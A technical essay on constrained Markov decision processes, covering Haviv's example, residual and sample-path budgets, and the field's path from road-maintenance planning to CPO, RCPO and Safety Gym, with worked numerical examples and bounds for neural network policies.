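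In the four-vertex graph with the edge from D to A removed, going from C to A with probability 7/15 met the target of 16/15 at γ = 1/2, even though the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle. At γ = 1/4, the same policy has a discounted total of 136/135 ≈ 1.0074, above the limit of 256/255 ≈ 1.0039. Early and late returns can offset each other under one discount factor, but a second factor weighs them differently, so the variation in return times shows up in the total.

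## Why the best policy depends on where the process starts

Even with a single discount factor, a constrained process may need a different policy for each starting state. Suppose the machine is already in Stopped when the operator takes over. The first step costs 1 before the operator can choose anything, which uses up 0.1 of the normalized budget of 0.18. The flow equation for Stopped becomes

x(Stopped) = 0.1 + 0.45 · x(Running, fast).

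The remaining 0.08 allows a share of 0.08/0.45 ≈ 0.178 for fast running, out of the 0.82 spent in Running. The operator should therefore run the machine fast with probability 0.178/0.82 ≈ 0.217 at each visit to Running, less than half the 0.488 that is best for a machine that starts there.

| Start for which the policy is optimal | Probability of fast | Reward and cost from Running | Reward and cost from Stopped |
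|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.488 | 1.220 and 0.180 | 1.098 and 0.262 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.352 | 1.167 and 0.137 | 1.051 and 0.223 |
| Stopped | 0.217 | 1.109 and 0.089 | 0.998 and 0.180 |

The first policy exceeds the budget by 46% if the machine starts in Stopped. The last policy stays within the budget from both starting states, but leaves half of it unused if the machine starts in Running. The middle policy meets the budget only on average over the two starting states.

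For the machine, this dependence fades as the discount factor approaches 1, because a single initial stop matters less. At γ = 0.99 the two probabilities are 0.443 and 0.419, and for long-run averages they are equal. In a multichain process, where different runs can end up permanently in different sets of states, the start can matter even for long-run averages.

### Haviv's example

Moshe Haviv published a much-discussed example of this in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces it with all its numbers. The process begins in a state we will call Start and moves with equal probability to chain 1 or to a state we will call Choice. In Choice, the agent takes either action a, which leads to chain 2, or action b, which leads to chain 3. The process never leaves a chain, and each chain contains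 some bad states.

| Chain | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2, after action a | 10 | 0.05 |
| 3, after action b | 20 | 0.10 |

The expected share of time in bad states may be at most 0.125. Action a gives 0.5 · 0.20 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.125, and action b gives 0.15. Always taking a is the only feasible policy, because any chance of taking b would push the share above the limit. If the process started in Choice, b would be well below the limit and would earn twice as much as a. An agent that reaches Choice can no longer enter chain 1, but the bad states in chain 1 still count toward the expected share from the original start, so b remains infeasible.

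Bellman's principle of optimality states that the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from whatever state the process reaches. Haviv's example violates this principle, and Haviv attributes the violation to the form of the constraint. How persuasive this is depends on what the budget is for. A regulator who limits the average over many copies of the process should want a, because half the copies enter chain 1 under any policy, and the average over all copies would be 0.15 if the rest took b. But someone who runs a single copy and has just reached Choice has little reason to care about chain 1.

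### Residual budgets

Chong and colleagues reply that the policy remains optimal in Choice, but for a smaller budget. Suppose the process is in state s at a given time with probability p, and let C′ be the average long-run cost of the runs that are elsewhere at that time. The residual budget in s is then

(b − (1 − p) · C′) / p.

For Choice this is (0.125 − 0.5 · 0.20)/0.5 = 0.05, which only action a satisfies.

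The principle still holds in this form. If another way of continuing from s met the residual budget and earned more, the agent could switch to it on reaching s at that time. The new policy would still meet the original budget and would earn more, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

Chong and colleagues prove their theorem using multipliers, but it does not cover Haviv's example. The theorem assumes that the penalized reward has the same long-run average in every chain the process can enter. In Haviv's example, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and a budget of 0.125, that average is −0.075λ in chain 1 and 10 + 0.075λ in chain 2, which are never equal. The direct argument does not require this assumption.

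They doubt that the residual budget would satisfy Haviv, and their "squander or save" example gives a good reason. A person wins a lottery with small probability ε and then decides whether to squander the money. A person who loses decides whether to buy a yacht. The expected share of time spent broke may be at most 0.3. Buying the yacht after losing leads to a share of 0.4, and not buying it leads to 0.2. Losers therefore do without the yacht, and the residual budget for winners is

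0.3 + 0.1 · (1 − ε)/ε.

If the chance of winning is 1%, this limit is 10.2. A share of time cannot exceed 1, so the budget no longer restricts winners, because their ruin is too unlikely to push the average over it. The best policy therefore lets them squander the money.

The example considers only deterministic choices. If losers could randomize, they would spend the large spare budget by sometimes buying the yacht. Winners would then squander the money only if that gave more enjoyment per unit of risk than a yacht does, so their decision would still depend on what losers can buy.

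Economists call a plan time consistent if a decision maker who solves the problem again later would still want to follow it. Chow and Pavone (2015) point out in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* that a constrained problem can fail this test even if its objective and constraint are each consistent measures of risk, such as expected cost. A limit on variance can even force the decision maker to pay more than they otherwise would. In one of their examples, the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. Paying 10 in the second stage gives a total of 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the decision maker has to pay 20 in the second stage whenever the first was free, so that the total is always 20.

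### Limits on every run

Haviv prefers a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run average cost along the realized path to stay within the limit with probability one. A policy meets this constraint from the start exactly when it meets it from every state it can reach, so the limit never has to change as the process runs. Under this constraint, winners in "squander or save" may no longer squander the money. In a variant by Chong and colleagues, only winners can buy a yacht without exceeding the limit, and the sample-path constraint sensibly lets them buy it while ruling it out for losers.

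Ross and Varadarajan's *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) proves that if any policy meets a sample-path constraint, there are stationary policies that meet it and come as close as desired to the best reward. In multichain models, this is not always true of an expected constraint, as Kallenberg's example with states A, B and C showed.

But the sample-path constraint makes Haviv's own example infeasible. Half of all runs enter chain 1 whatever the agent decides, and the share of bad states there is 0.20. Chong and colleagues recommend constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect. The limit of 0.125 would then apply in chains 2 and 3 but not in chain 1, and b would be optimal from both Start and Choice. However, the original guarantee would no longer hold, because the expected share of bad states from Start would rise to 0.15.

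The same trouble arises with discounted totals. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, notes that a limit on the total cost of every run often leaves no feasible policy. Such a limit suits resource allocation problems, because the agent knows how much each action will use. In Piunovskiy's example, a server can work faster at an extra cost while a customer is present. If every run has a fixed limit on the total extra cost, the only optimal policy is to work fast whenever a customer is present until the money runs out. If the limit is on the expected discounted cost, many policies are optimal, because the server can save some of the money for later without loss.

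### Keeping the original multiplier

An operator who wants to keep the expected budget has to decide what to do when the process starts in or reaches another state. One option is to keep the multiplier λ from the original problem and maximize the penalized reward r − λc from every state. The optimal actions then do not depend on the starting state.

In Haviv's example, b earns 10 more per step than a and adds 0.05 to the share of bad states, so it yields 200 units of extra reward per unit of extra cost. Any multiplier of 200 or more is optimal from Start, and above 200 the agent still prefers a when it reaches Choice. If the process started in Choice, the multiplier would be 0 and the agent would take b.

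This option does not guarantee that the budget is met from any other start. The machine's optimal multiplier is 11/9 from both Running and Stopped. Fast and slow running tie at that multiplier, so it does not determine the probability of running fast, which must fall from 0.488 to 0.217 when the machine starts in Stopped. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, find a similar failure in problems with a fixed number of stages. The solution for a fixed multiplier tacitly depends on the original state and limit, so it is not time consistent.

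### Carrying the budget in the state

The second option adds the remaining budget to the state. Let W(s, d) be the best total reward from state s if the expected total cost from then on may be at most d. As in McMahan's method for several constraints, the agent chooses an action a and a budget d(s′) for each possible next state, here so as to maximize

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′, d(s′)),

subject to

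c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s′) ≤ d.

W is minus infinity at any budget that no policy can meet. An agent that randomizes can also divide its budget between the outcomes of a coin toss. Chen and Blankenship's *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control* (2004) derives equations of this kind and proves that they have a unique solution. Chow and Pavone use a version for a fixed number of steps that also covers other measures of risk.

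The agent may give one next state more of the budget than another, provided the expected total stays within d. Carpentier and colleagues show that a limit on an expected final cost is equivalent to a limit that every run must meet, if the agent may also raise the limit for some random outcomes and lower it for others so that the changes average to zero. In Haviv's example, the budget of 0.125 rises by 0.075 in chain 1 and falls by 0.075 in Choice.

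Without such bets, the method reduces to the one Wachi and colleagues describe for limits that apply to every run. *Sauté RL* (2022) adds this kind of remaining budget to the state in deep reinforcement learning. Because the initial budget is part of the initial state, one trained policy can work for several budgets. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) allows more general rules for updating the budget, as long as they help enforce the original constraint, and identifies the pairs of state and budget from which the agent can still meet that constraint.

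The larger state makes the problem harder to solve. Chang objects that Chen and Blankenship's equation requires a search over every way of assigning budgets to states. Piunovskiy and Mao's alternative uses the probability distribution over states and the expected remaining budget, but Piunovskiy considers the two methods almost equally demanding. Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023) object on principle, arguing in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* that past outcomes should not change a safety guarantee.

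A larger state can still be worthwhile when the agent learns from experience. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add the total overrun so far, z, to the state and subtract the increase in a penalty Φ(z) from the reward at each step. These increases add up to the final penalty, so the agent maximizes its total reward minus Φ of the final overrun. Φ is zero when there is no overrun and grows quadratically at first, then linearly. The linear growth keeps the penalty for any single step bounded.

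The reward function on the larger state space stays fixed, whereas a changing multiplier would keep altering it. For weakly communicating models with finitely many states and actions, the regret and the total overrun after T steps are of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) for the earlier efficient methods. However, the grid of overrun values has order T^(3/2) points, and a direct implementation takes order |S|² · |A| · T^(5/2) operations. The proof also assumes that some optimal stationary policy has the same average reward and cost from every starting state.

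### Imposing the limit from every state

The third option is to limit the expected remaining cost from every state, much as Gan and Mandal do after every history. If the limit for the machine is 0.18 from both Running and Stopped, a stationary policy can run fast with probability at most 0.217. Starting from Running, it then earns 1.109 instead of 1.220. An operator with memory can do better by always running fast until the first breakdown, then running fast with probability 0.217. The expected remaining cost after each breakdown is then exactly 0.18, and the reward from Running is 1.18.

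There may be states from which no policy can meet the limit. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so no policy can avoid an obstacle 30 metres ahead. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, therefore apply the limit only to initial states from which some policy can meet it. They train a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. The multiplier keeps growing in states where the limit is impossible to meet, which helps to identify them.

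They prove that if every initial state is feasible, a policy that meets the limit from each of them also meets it on average. Requiring the policy to meet the limit from each state therefore cannot raise the optimal reward. Under strong convexity assumptions, they also prove that this requirement does not lower the optimal reward, so the two problems have the same optimum. For stationary policies, however, the optimal rewards differ if the machine starts in either state with equal probability. The average budget then allows a reward of 1.109, while separate limits allow only 1.053.

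Networks of multipliers are also hard to train. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that adjusting a multiplier too much or too late in one state affects similar states and amplifies the oscillations of ordinary multiplier methods. They add a quadratic penalty and train the network towards a computed target, which made training more stable in their experiments.

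Imposing the limit from every state still rules out action b in Haviv's example, because Start is one of those states. Misra and colleagues give each state its own multiplier and report that b is optimal from both Start and Choice. However, their calculation for Start counts the risk in chain 1 but not in chain 3. Including both gives a total of 0.15, which exceeds the limit of 0.125 they impose at Start.

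### How far the optimal value can move

Someone who has solved a CMDP for one initial distribution may want to know whether it is worth solving again for another. Tercan and Ozay give three bounds on the new optimal value. The first is the duality bound used earlier for changes in the budgets. For a new distribution μ′, the old dual solution v, λ shows that the optimal value is at most

(1 − γ) Σ μ′(s) v(s) + Σ λᵢbᵢ.

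For a machine that starts in Stopped, the solution computed for Running gives a bound of 0.1 · 7.78 + 0.22 = 0.998, which equals the best reward. The bound is looser when the multiplier depends on the starting state. With a budget of 0.35, for example, always running fast is feasible from Running but not from Stopped, where its cost is 0.379. The multiplier for Running is then 0, and the resulting bound for Stopped is 1.241, compared with an optimum of 1.206.

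The second bound estimates how much the solution of a linear program can change when its right-hand side changes. The third uses the fact that the optimal value is concave in the initial distribution, but it requires solving the problem separately for every starting state and for the uniform distribution.

Tercan and Ozay tested the bounds on 100 random CMDPs with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. They measured each change in the starting distribution by the share of probability that moves to other states. The table gives the median gap between the bound and the true optimum, as a percentage of the optimum.

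| Bound | 25–50% moved | 50–75% moved | 75–100% moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duality | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.297 |
| Perturbation | 1.99 | 3.69 | 9.11 |
| Concavity | 9.01 | 18.70 | 61.24 |

The perturbation and concavity methods also give lower bounds. Tercan and Ozay state the perturbation bound for any new starting distribution, but it requires at least that some policy be feasible from that distribution. With a budget of 0.05, the machine has a feasible policy from Running but none from Stopped, where the first step alone costs 0.1.

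Even with a good bound on the optimal value, we must check separately that the old policy is still feasible. This is easy because the cost of a fixed policy is a weighted average of its costs from the individual states. Tercan and Ozay check both feasibility and value for a pendulum that the agent must balance upright, with one budget for time under water and another for energy. They drew 100 random initial distributions and counted how often a policy stayed feasible and came within 0.01 of the optimum. The policy computed for a uniform start met both conditions in 51% of cases, compared with 33% for the policy computed for a start near the top and 1% for the one computed for a start at the bottom.

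The duality bound confirmed 51%, 26% and 1% in 0.03 seconds, while solving every case again took about 16 minutes. The policy for a start near the top usually failed by exceeding the energy budget. A pendulum that starts there needs little force to stay upright, so the policy can use a lot of force in states it rarely visits and still stay within the budget.

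## How the framework moved from operations research to deep safe reinforcement learning

Most of the theory described so far assumes that the transition probabilities are known. The operations researchers who developed it often knew them, because they studied roads, machines and queues that engineers had observed for years. Reinforcement learning researchers later applied the same constrained problem to robots with far too many states to list, so they had to replace the linear program one part at a time.

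### Replacement problems and Arizona's highways

De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne introduced linear programs for Markov decision processes in the early 1960s. A limit on how often something fails adds one constraint to these programs. Cyrus Derman studied such limits as early as 1963 in *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, which covers when to replace equipment if the probability of failure has to stay within given bounds.

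Arizona's transportation department applied the idea to a whole road network. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a model that produced maintenance policies for all 7,400 miles of the state's highways. According to *20/30 Hindsight* (1996), a later account, the model used a Markov process to represent how traffic and weather wear down the pavement and how much it improves at different levels of funding. A linear program then found the cheapest way to keep the network at specified standards. In the terms used here, the reward is negative spending, and the standards, rather than the money, are the budgets.

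Randomized policies are easy to accept in road maintenance because the occupancy measure can represent the share of the network that is in a given condition and gets a given treatment. If the best policy resurfaces roads in middling condition with probability 0.3, the department can resurface 30% of those miles. The multiplier on a standard is also useful to a legislature because it estimates how much the state would save by relaxing that standard slightly.

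Golabi and colleagues, who developed the system, report that it saved Arizona $14 million in its first year, fiscal 1980–81, or almost a third of the state's road preservation budget. They forecast savings of $101 million over the next four years. Alaska later adopted a Markov decision model too. Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni projected savings of $3.9 million a year there, compared with an average budget of $28 million over the previous ten years. Committees of directors and commissioners set Alaska's target road conditions, so senior officials chose the limits in the model.

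Arizona used its probabilistic tools for about two decades. Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006), in *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*, explain that the department then wanted software that would also support day-to-day maintenance and individual repair projects. A model that works with shares of the road network is less suited to that because it gives the fraction of roads to resurface but not which stretch to do first. The consultancy that wrote the 2006 report supplied the replacement, which predicts the condition of individual road sections from regression curves and selects treatments with decision trees. It still optimizes under constraints, finding either the money needed to reach a given condition or the best condition for a given amount of money.

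### Queues and Altman's book

The other main set of problems came from communication networks. A network operator wants high throughput, short delays and few lost messages, and these goals conflict. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) developed a unified theory for a single controller with several such objectives.

In a simple example of these problems, messages arrive at random at the same average rate at which a line can send them, and the operator may turn messages away. The average number of messages in the system, including the one being sent, must not exceed 1.2. Admitting messages only when fewer than two are present makes 0, 1 and 2 messages equally likely, so the average is 1 and the line is busy two thirds of the time. Raising the threshold to three increases the busy share to 3/4, but the average rises to 1.5, which exceeds the limit. The best policy within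 the limit always admits a message when fewer than two are present, admits it with probability 1/3 when exactly two are present, and otherwise turns it away. The average is then exactly 1.2, and the line is busy 70% of the time. The operator randomizes at only one queue length, consistent with the counting bound for one budget.

Altman's book has a chapter on flow and service control in a single-server queue. Its first part covers finite models with discounted and average costs. The second part extends the theory to infinite state spaces, which queues of unbounded length require. The third part covers approximation and sensitivity to changes in the model, including the effects of truncating the state space or letting the discount factor approach 1. No chapter covers learning the model from data, but later papers on robots and neural networks cite the book as the standard reference for the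 problem they try to solve.

### Learning without a model

Borkar's *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (2005) presents an algorithm that learns from experience instead of using known transition probabilities. The actor is the current policy, and the critic is a set of estimates of how good each state is under that policy. The algorithm is for long-run averages and stores its estimates in a table.

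For long-run averages, the critic can learn from the same quantities that appear in the dual linear program. Let g be the estimated average reward after penalties and h(s) the estimated bias of state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r and cost c, the algorithm computes the error

δ = r − λc − g + h(s′) − h(s)

and moves its estimates slightly in the direction of δ. For the machine with λ = 1, the correct values are g = 1, h(Running) = 0 and h(Stopped) = −2. Running fast then gives an error of +1 if the machine keeps running and −1 if it breaks down. With a breakdown probability of 0.5, these errors average zero and the estimates stay where they are on average. The operator never needs to know that probability, because the machine breaks down at the right rate by itself. The actor uses the same errors, and makes an action more likely if its errors tend to be positive.

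The algorithm also adjusts the multiplier λ as in dual descent, raising it when costs exceed the budget. Borkar justified this with the envelope theorem from mathematical economics. The best policy changes with λ, but that change has no first-order effect on the dual function because the current policy already maximizes the Lagrangian. The algorithm updates λ much more slowly than the policy, an ordering that Szepesvári criticizes.

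A table needs an entry for every state, which is impractical for a robot arm whose grid has 10¹² points. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer parameters, such as a weighted sum of a few features of the state, so states with similar features share what the algorithm learns. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation for discounted cost constrained Markov decision processes*, introduced what he describes as the first such algorithm for several inequality constraints. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced one for long-run averages. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that function approximation weakens the guarantees.

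### Constrained Policy Optimization

Three papers from 2017 to 2019 applied the CMDP framework to neural network policies, which take the state as input and output action probabilities. Their experimental results are now outdated, but the papers show which parts of the theory researchers kept.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) state the standard discounted CMDP, with stationary policies and limits on expected discounted costs. Their method, CPO, aims to have every policy during training satisfy these limits at least approximately, whereas earlier primal-dual methods aimed for this only at the end of training.

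CPO improves the policy in small steps. Let πₖ be the current policy and xₖ(s) its share of time in state s. The advantage A(s, a) is the change in total reward from taking action a once in s and then returning to πₖ, and A_C(s, a) is the same for cost. The next policy π maximizes

Σ xₖ(s) π(a | s) A(s, a)

subject to

C(πₖ) + Σ xₖ(s) π(a | s) A_C(s, a) ≤ b,

and it must also stay within a "trust region" around πₖ. This means that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ, may be at most δ. The left side of the budget constraint would be the exact cost of π if xₖ were replaced by the new policy's own state shares. CPO uses the old shares because it has samples from them.

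Suppose the operator currently runs the machine fast with probability 0.4, at a cost of 0.153. The cost advantage is 0.229 for fast and −0.153 for slow, and the machine spends 84.7% of its time in Running. The estimated cost reaches 0.18 when the probability of running fast is 0.485. The true cost at that probability is 0.179, so a single step almost reaches the optimal probability of 0.488.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a step can exceed the budget. In normalized units, the cost of the new policy is at most

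b + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ),

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. A trust region of δ = 0.013 is just large enough for the machine's step, and the formula then allows a cost of up to 0.227. The actual cost of 0.179 is much lower, but the formula has to hold for every process.

With thousands of network parameters, even this step takes too much computation to solve exactly, so CPO approximates the reward and costs as linear in the parameters and the divergence as quadratic. The dual of this simplified problem has only one unknown per budget and one for the trust region. CPO solves it from scratch at every step, so its multipliers do not lag behind the policy. If sampling errors have already pushed the policy too far over its budget, the next step only reduces cost.

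Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a narrower safe area, and in another it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit in every experiment. A primal-dual method usually met the limit eventually but often exceeded it earlier in training. With this method, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th round of training, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations for the point mass but could substantially reduce its reward.

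With a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the circling ant ignored the safe area and incurred very high costs. With a fixed penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. One would expect this from the machine's dual function, since the machine's best policy jumps from always fast to always slow as the penalty passes 11/9.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor sought a method that could also handle other kinds of limit, such as limits on the average cost per step or the probability of failure. Their CMDP maximizes expected discounted reward subject to a limit on the expected value of a general function of the costs. A critic cannot always learn such a function, because it may not satisfy a Bellman equation. RCPO therefore trains the policy on the penalized reward r − λc with ordinary discounting,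 but adjusts λ according to whether complete runs meet the original limit.

RCPO uses the Lagrangian from the theory and updates its multiplier slowly, as Borkar's algorithm does. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the limit if every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets it. Their example is a robot with a limit on its average torque, which it can always meet by not moving.

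In a small grid world, a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks, with its crash probability limited to 1% or 50%. RCPO converged faster and with less variation than a direct Lagrangian method. In the main experiment, six simulated robots had to keep their average torque below 25% so that their motors would last longer. Each entry gives average torque, then reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | RCPO |
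|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The same fixed penalty is too low for two robots and leaves much of the budget unused for the other four. RCPO comes within two percentage points of the limit for five robots, although three of these slightly exceed it. It does badly on the walker, which earns more than five times as much reward without any penalty and still meets the limit.

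The theory of mixtures also shows that RCPO did not find the optimal policy for the ant. Using the unpenalized policy for 45% of runs and the RCPO policy for the rest would keep the ant's expected torque just below 25% and earn a reward of about 1,158, compared with 1,032 for RCPO alone.

### Safety Gym

By 2019, researchers were testing their methods on different tasks and measuring safety in different ways. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the CMDP as the common formulation and released Safety Gym, a shared set of tests. Each of three simulated robots has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. With two levels of difficulty, this gives 18 environments, and the layout changes at random for every run.

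"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses a CMDP without discounting. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, each step with an unsafe event has a cost of 1, and the expected total cost per run may be at most 25. The paper reports the final policy's reward and cost, as well as the average cost per step over all of training, because a robot that learns in the real world can do damage while it learns.

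The experiments compared CPO with PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms for unconstrained problems, and with versions of both that adjust a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives results averaged over all 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO.

| Method | Reward | Overrun of the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
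| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The simple multiplier methods nearly met the limit, whereas CPO still exceeded it by 59% as much as PPO did. This reversed the 2017 result, and Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder. They also left out the learned failure predictor that the 2017 version used to add a safety margin. That probably explains little of the difference, because CPO had nearly met its limits in 2017 without the predictor.

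Enforcing safety constraints greatly reduced reward in these tests. The four-legged robot learned to walk well without constraints, but earned almost no reward when a Lagrange multiplier was used to enforce them. Each result comes from three training runs per environment, and Ray and colleagues caution that better tuning might improve any of the methods.

### The case for a budget instead of a penalty

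Ray and colleagues argue that designers should specify safety separately from the task. A designer who uses a penalty has to decide how heavily to weigh harm against task performance, and can't check before training whether a given weight will produce safe behaviour. A budget lets the designer specify the acceptable amount of harm directly. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be profitable despite a fixed fine. With a budget, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

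In the machine example, the correct penalty depends on the probability of a breakdown, which the designer may not know. If running fast causes a breakdown with probability q, the optimal multiplier is (1 − 0.9q)/(0.9q), as long as the budget binds. For q = 0.5, this is 11/9. Suppose the designer fixes the penalty at that value but the true probability is 0.4. The correct multiplier is then 1.78, so the penalty is too low, the operator always runs the machine fast, and the cost is 0.265 instead of 0.18. If the true probability is 0.6, the penalty is too high and the operator always runs it slow. A budget of 0.18 sets the same limit on the cost in all three cases.

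Ray and colleagues add that there is usually a point beyond which reducing unsafe events further brings no meaningful benefit. A budget can express this, whereas a fixed penalty rewards every further reduction at the same rate. They also object that a fixed penalty does not account for safety requirements that apply during training. Their own benchmark does little to resolve this problem, because the standard methods they tested must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them.

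A budget still implies an exchange rate, given by the optimal multiplier, and that rate may turn out to be unreasonable. If a factory must give up a day's production to avoid one more scratched vase, the designer should probably relax the limit. With a budget, the designer can look at this rate after training instead of guessing it beforehand.

Ray and colleagues describe a more basic objection, that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the costs. For example, the easier version of their goal task contains a fragile vase, but hitting it incurs no cost, so a robot can break it and still satisfy every constraint.

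The benchmark's single cost also sets how different harms are weighed against each other. In the benchmark's experiments, a step in which the robot touches a moving obstacle counts as much as a step in which it presses a wrong button. If one of these does far more harm than the other, the agent can stay within the total limit by avoiding the less harmful events and accepting the more harmful ones. Separate limits for each kind of event would prevent this, but the designer would have more limits to choose.

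Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with learning from human judgments, because methods that learn a reward function from those judgments can also learn a cost function. They conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it should not do makes the prohibitions easier to reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. This is plausible for general prohibitions, though they did not test it in these experiments.

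### After Safety Gym

Other work from the same period addressed the multiplier's instability. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes a 2019 DeepMind paper by Bohez and coauthors, *Value Constrained Model-Free Continuous Control*, that bounded the multipliers and used a neural network to predict a different one for each starting state. The network could also take the constraint's limit as an input, so that one policy covered many limits, and this reduced the oscillations. In the robot tasks, the constraint was a minimum success rate and the objective was to save energy, just as Arizona's roads had to meet a standard as cheaply as possible.

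Later benchmarks extended Safety Gym. *GUARD* (2023) builds on its code and is designed to let researchers compare existing algorithms under the same conditions and add their own. *Safety-Gymnasium*, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023, last revised October 2024), is a unified benchmark. A 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues covers which form the constraint should take, a question that shared benchmarks cannot settle. In 2026, Mestres and colleagues applied constrained training to robots, and Amaya-Corredor and coauthors applied it to large groups of agents.

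The experiments in the CPO, RCPO and Safety Gym papers took place in simulators, while Arizona used its linear program to manage real roads. The highway engineers could plan from a model of how pavement wears, but a learning robot has to discover the consequences of its actions by trying them. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world where simulators are inadequate, especially for AI systems that interact with people, such as a question-answering system that should not mislead users about medical emergencies. Researchers have since applied the Lagrangian method to language models, using one learned model to score helpfulness as the reward and another to score harmfulness as the cost.

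## Which guarantees hold for neural network policies

Paternain and colleagues proved zero duality gap for continuous states and actions, so their theorem covers a simulated robot as well as the two-state machine. But the theorem is about the best of all possible policies. A researcher who trains a neural network searches a smaller set of policies, using estimated costs instead of true ones and an algorithm that may stop at a poor policy. The finished policy may also run without the randomness it had in training, and a benchmark may add up its costs differently.

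### Policies that a network can represent

Paternain and colleagues call a class of policies ε-universal if, for every policy π, it contains a policy π′ with

Σₐ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)| ≤ ε in every state s,

where an integral replaces the sum if actions are continuous. With two actions, ε = 0.01 means that the class can match any action probability to within 0.005.

Small errors build up because slightly different actions lead to slightly different states. The two policies' distributions over state-action pairs differ by at most ε at the first step, 2ε at the second, and so on. The occupancy measures therefore differ in total by at most the discounted average of these bounds, which is ε/(1 − γ).

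Let B₀ be the largest absolute reward per step and B the largest absolute cost. Tighten every budget by Bε/(1 − γ) and take the optimal policy for the tighter budgets. Its nearest match in the class meets the original budgets and earns at most B₀ε/(1 − γ) less. The tightening itself loses at most ‖λ‖Bε/(1 − γ), where ‖λ‖ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for the tighter budgets. The class therefore loses at most

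(B₀ + ‖λ‖B) · ε/(1 − γ)

in normalized reward.

Paternain and colleagues state this formula for total reward, but their proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when it converts occupancy measures to totals. The bound should be (B₀ + ‖λ‖B)ε/(1 − γ)². For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and B₀ = B = ‖λ‖ = 1, the published formula limits the loss to 2 out of a possible 100. The corrected formula gives 200, which is more than the maximum possible loss, so the bound is uninformative.

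The loss can exceed 2. For example, an agent earns 1 per step until it presses a stop button, and its network cannot lower the probability of pressing it below 0.5% per step. The class of policies the network can represent is ε-universal for ε = 0.01, but its best total reward is 1/(1 − 0.99 · 0.995) ≈ 66.9 instead of 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 2, ε must be 0.0001, so the network must match probabilities to within 0.005 percentage points.

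The bound is also weak for the machine. With ε = 0.01, the normalized loss is at most (2 + 11/9) · 0.1 ≈ 0.32, which guarantees a reward of only 0.90, less than the always-slow policy earns. With ε = 0.02, the tightening of 0.20 exceeds the budget of 0.18, so the formula gives no bound.

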